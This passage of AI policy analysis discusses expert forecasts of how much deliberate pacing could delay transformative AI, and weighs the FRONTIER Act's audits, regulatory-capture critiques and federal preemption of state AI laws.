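The grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures asked forecasters at the Swift Centre how long deliberate pacing would delay AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The forecasters put the chance of a delay of a year or more at 19%, counting both voluntary and compulsory measures. Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, calculates a median delay of about four months from their answers. The mean is higher, at about eight months, because a few long delays raise it.

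The panel's typical case is a slowdown of four months. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period, one of Amodei's five principles, might achieve about that much on its own.

The forecasters disagreed most about whether government rules would cause at least a month's delay. Four put the chance at 25% to 30%, while four others put it at 55% to 70%. The four who gave the lower odds tended to expect powerful AI sooner. If they are right, legislation is least likely in the scenarios where the key decisions come early.

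Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%, mostly because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would agree to slow down. Given the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay, the chance of a two-year delay is between 3% and 15%. Several thought a long delay would need government action, which an AI-caused catastrophe would make more likely. They expected states to try pacing sooner than the federal government, but to be less able to cause a long delay.

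Oscar estimates that pacing might raise the chance of no such AI by the end of 2028 from about 20% to 40%, which would roughly double the value of work that takes a few years to have an effect. This is a reason to start now on laws that will take years. But the calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whenever such AI arrives, and the split among the forecasters suggests that it isn't. Oscar also thinks the panel may underrate short pauses, since a few months could give legislators time to pass a longer one.

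### Regulatory capture and state law

Critics on opposite sides accuse AI companies of trying to write their own rules. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to serve its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes nearly the reverse complaint, that an industry racing for market share and investors' money shouldn't police itself. Karpf's summary in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) shares Gyges's objection that METR, unlike a bank examiner, isn't backed by government penalties.

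Exempting smaller companies partly addresses the first complaint. The FRONTIER Act's continuous audits would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Amodei's principles would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period is a greater burden when the jump between models is bigger, so the leader would often lose the most. Rules that burden their supporters this much are a poor way to exclude competitors, although a licence to train could still exclude them if officials granted it mainly to companies they already knew.

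Karpf's complaint is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic's leaked bill gives it some support. The FRONTIER Act includes real penalties, but each large developer would hire its own auditor. The Commerce Department could revoke the licence of an auditor that wasn't independent or that approved unsafe models. But the auditor would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it had committed wilful misconduct, so it would have less to fear from being lenient. OpenAI supports the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support might mean that the audits are sensible, or that OpenAI doesn't expect them to hurt the company.

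Federal legislation could also override state laws that already work. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk reporting, audits and incidents, and its sponsors' summary names SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as targets. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, argues that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. But if the override took effect as soon as the bill became law, developers might have no enforceable framework for up to a year, until the federal one was due. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

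The Great American draft would have gone further by overriding, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI development. It would have spared laws on how people use or deploy models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). But it defined development as anything a developer does before deployment, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That definition could easily include using an unreleased model for research, so the draft could have blocked California's proposed waiting period and research cap. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override might not affect either.

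In his November essay, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm even when they complied with that law. Mowshowitz agrees and would let federal law displace only state rules on exactly the same subject. If the key decisions come early, there is a strong case for letting states act, because California could have new rules in force before Congress finished a first draft.

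Others object that legislators don't yet understand the danger well enough to write rules. Amodei conceded in June that this had made good policies hard to design while AI's larger effects were still in the future. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce review its framework rules every year, which would help with technical details. The reviews couldn't fix a badly chosen trigger, because only Congress could change the definition of catastrophic risk.

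If AI changes the economy before it takes over research, that mistake will matter less. Legislators will have time to see how the first orders work and amend the law, and a power to stop a model in an emergency will still be useful against cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the key decisions come in 2027, Congress may get only one attempt, and a power that takes effect when the president signs the law is the part most likely to be ready in time.
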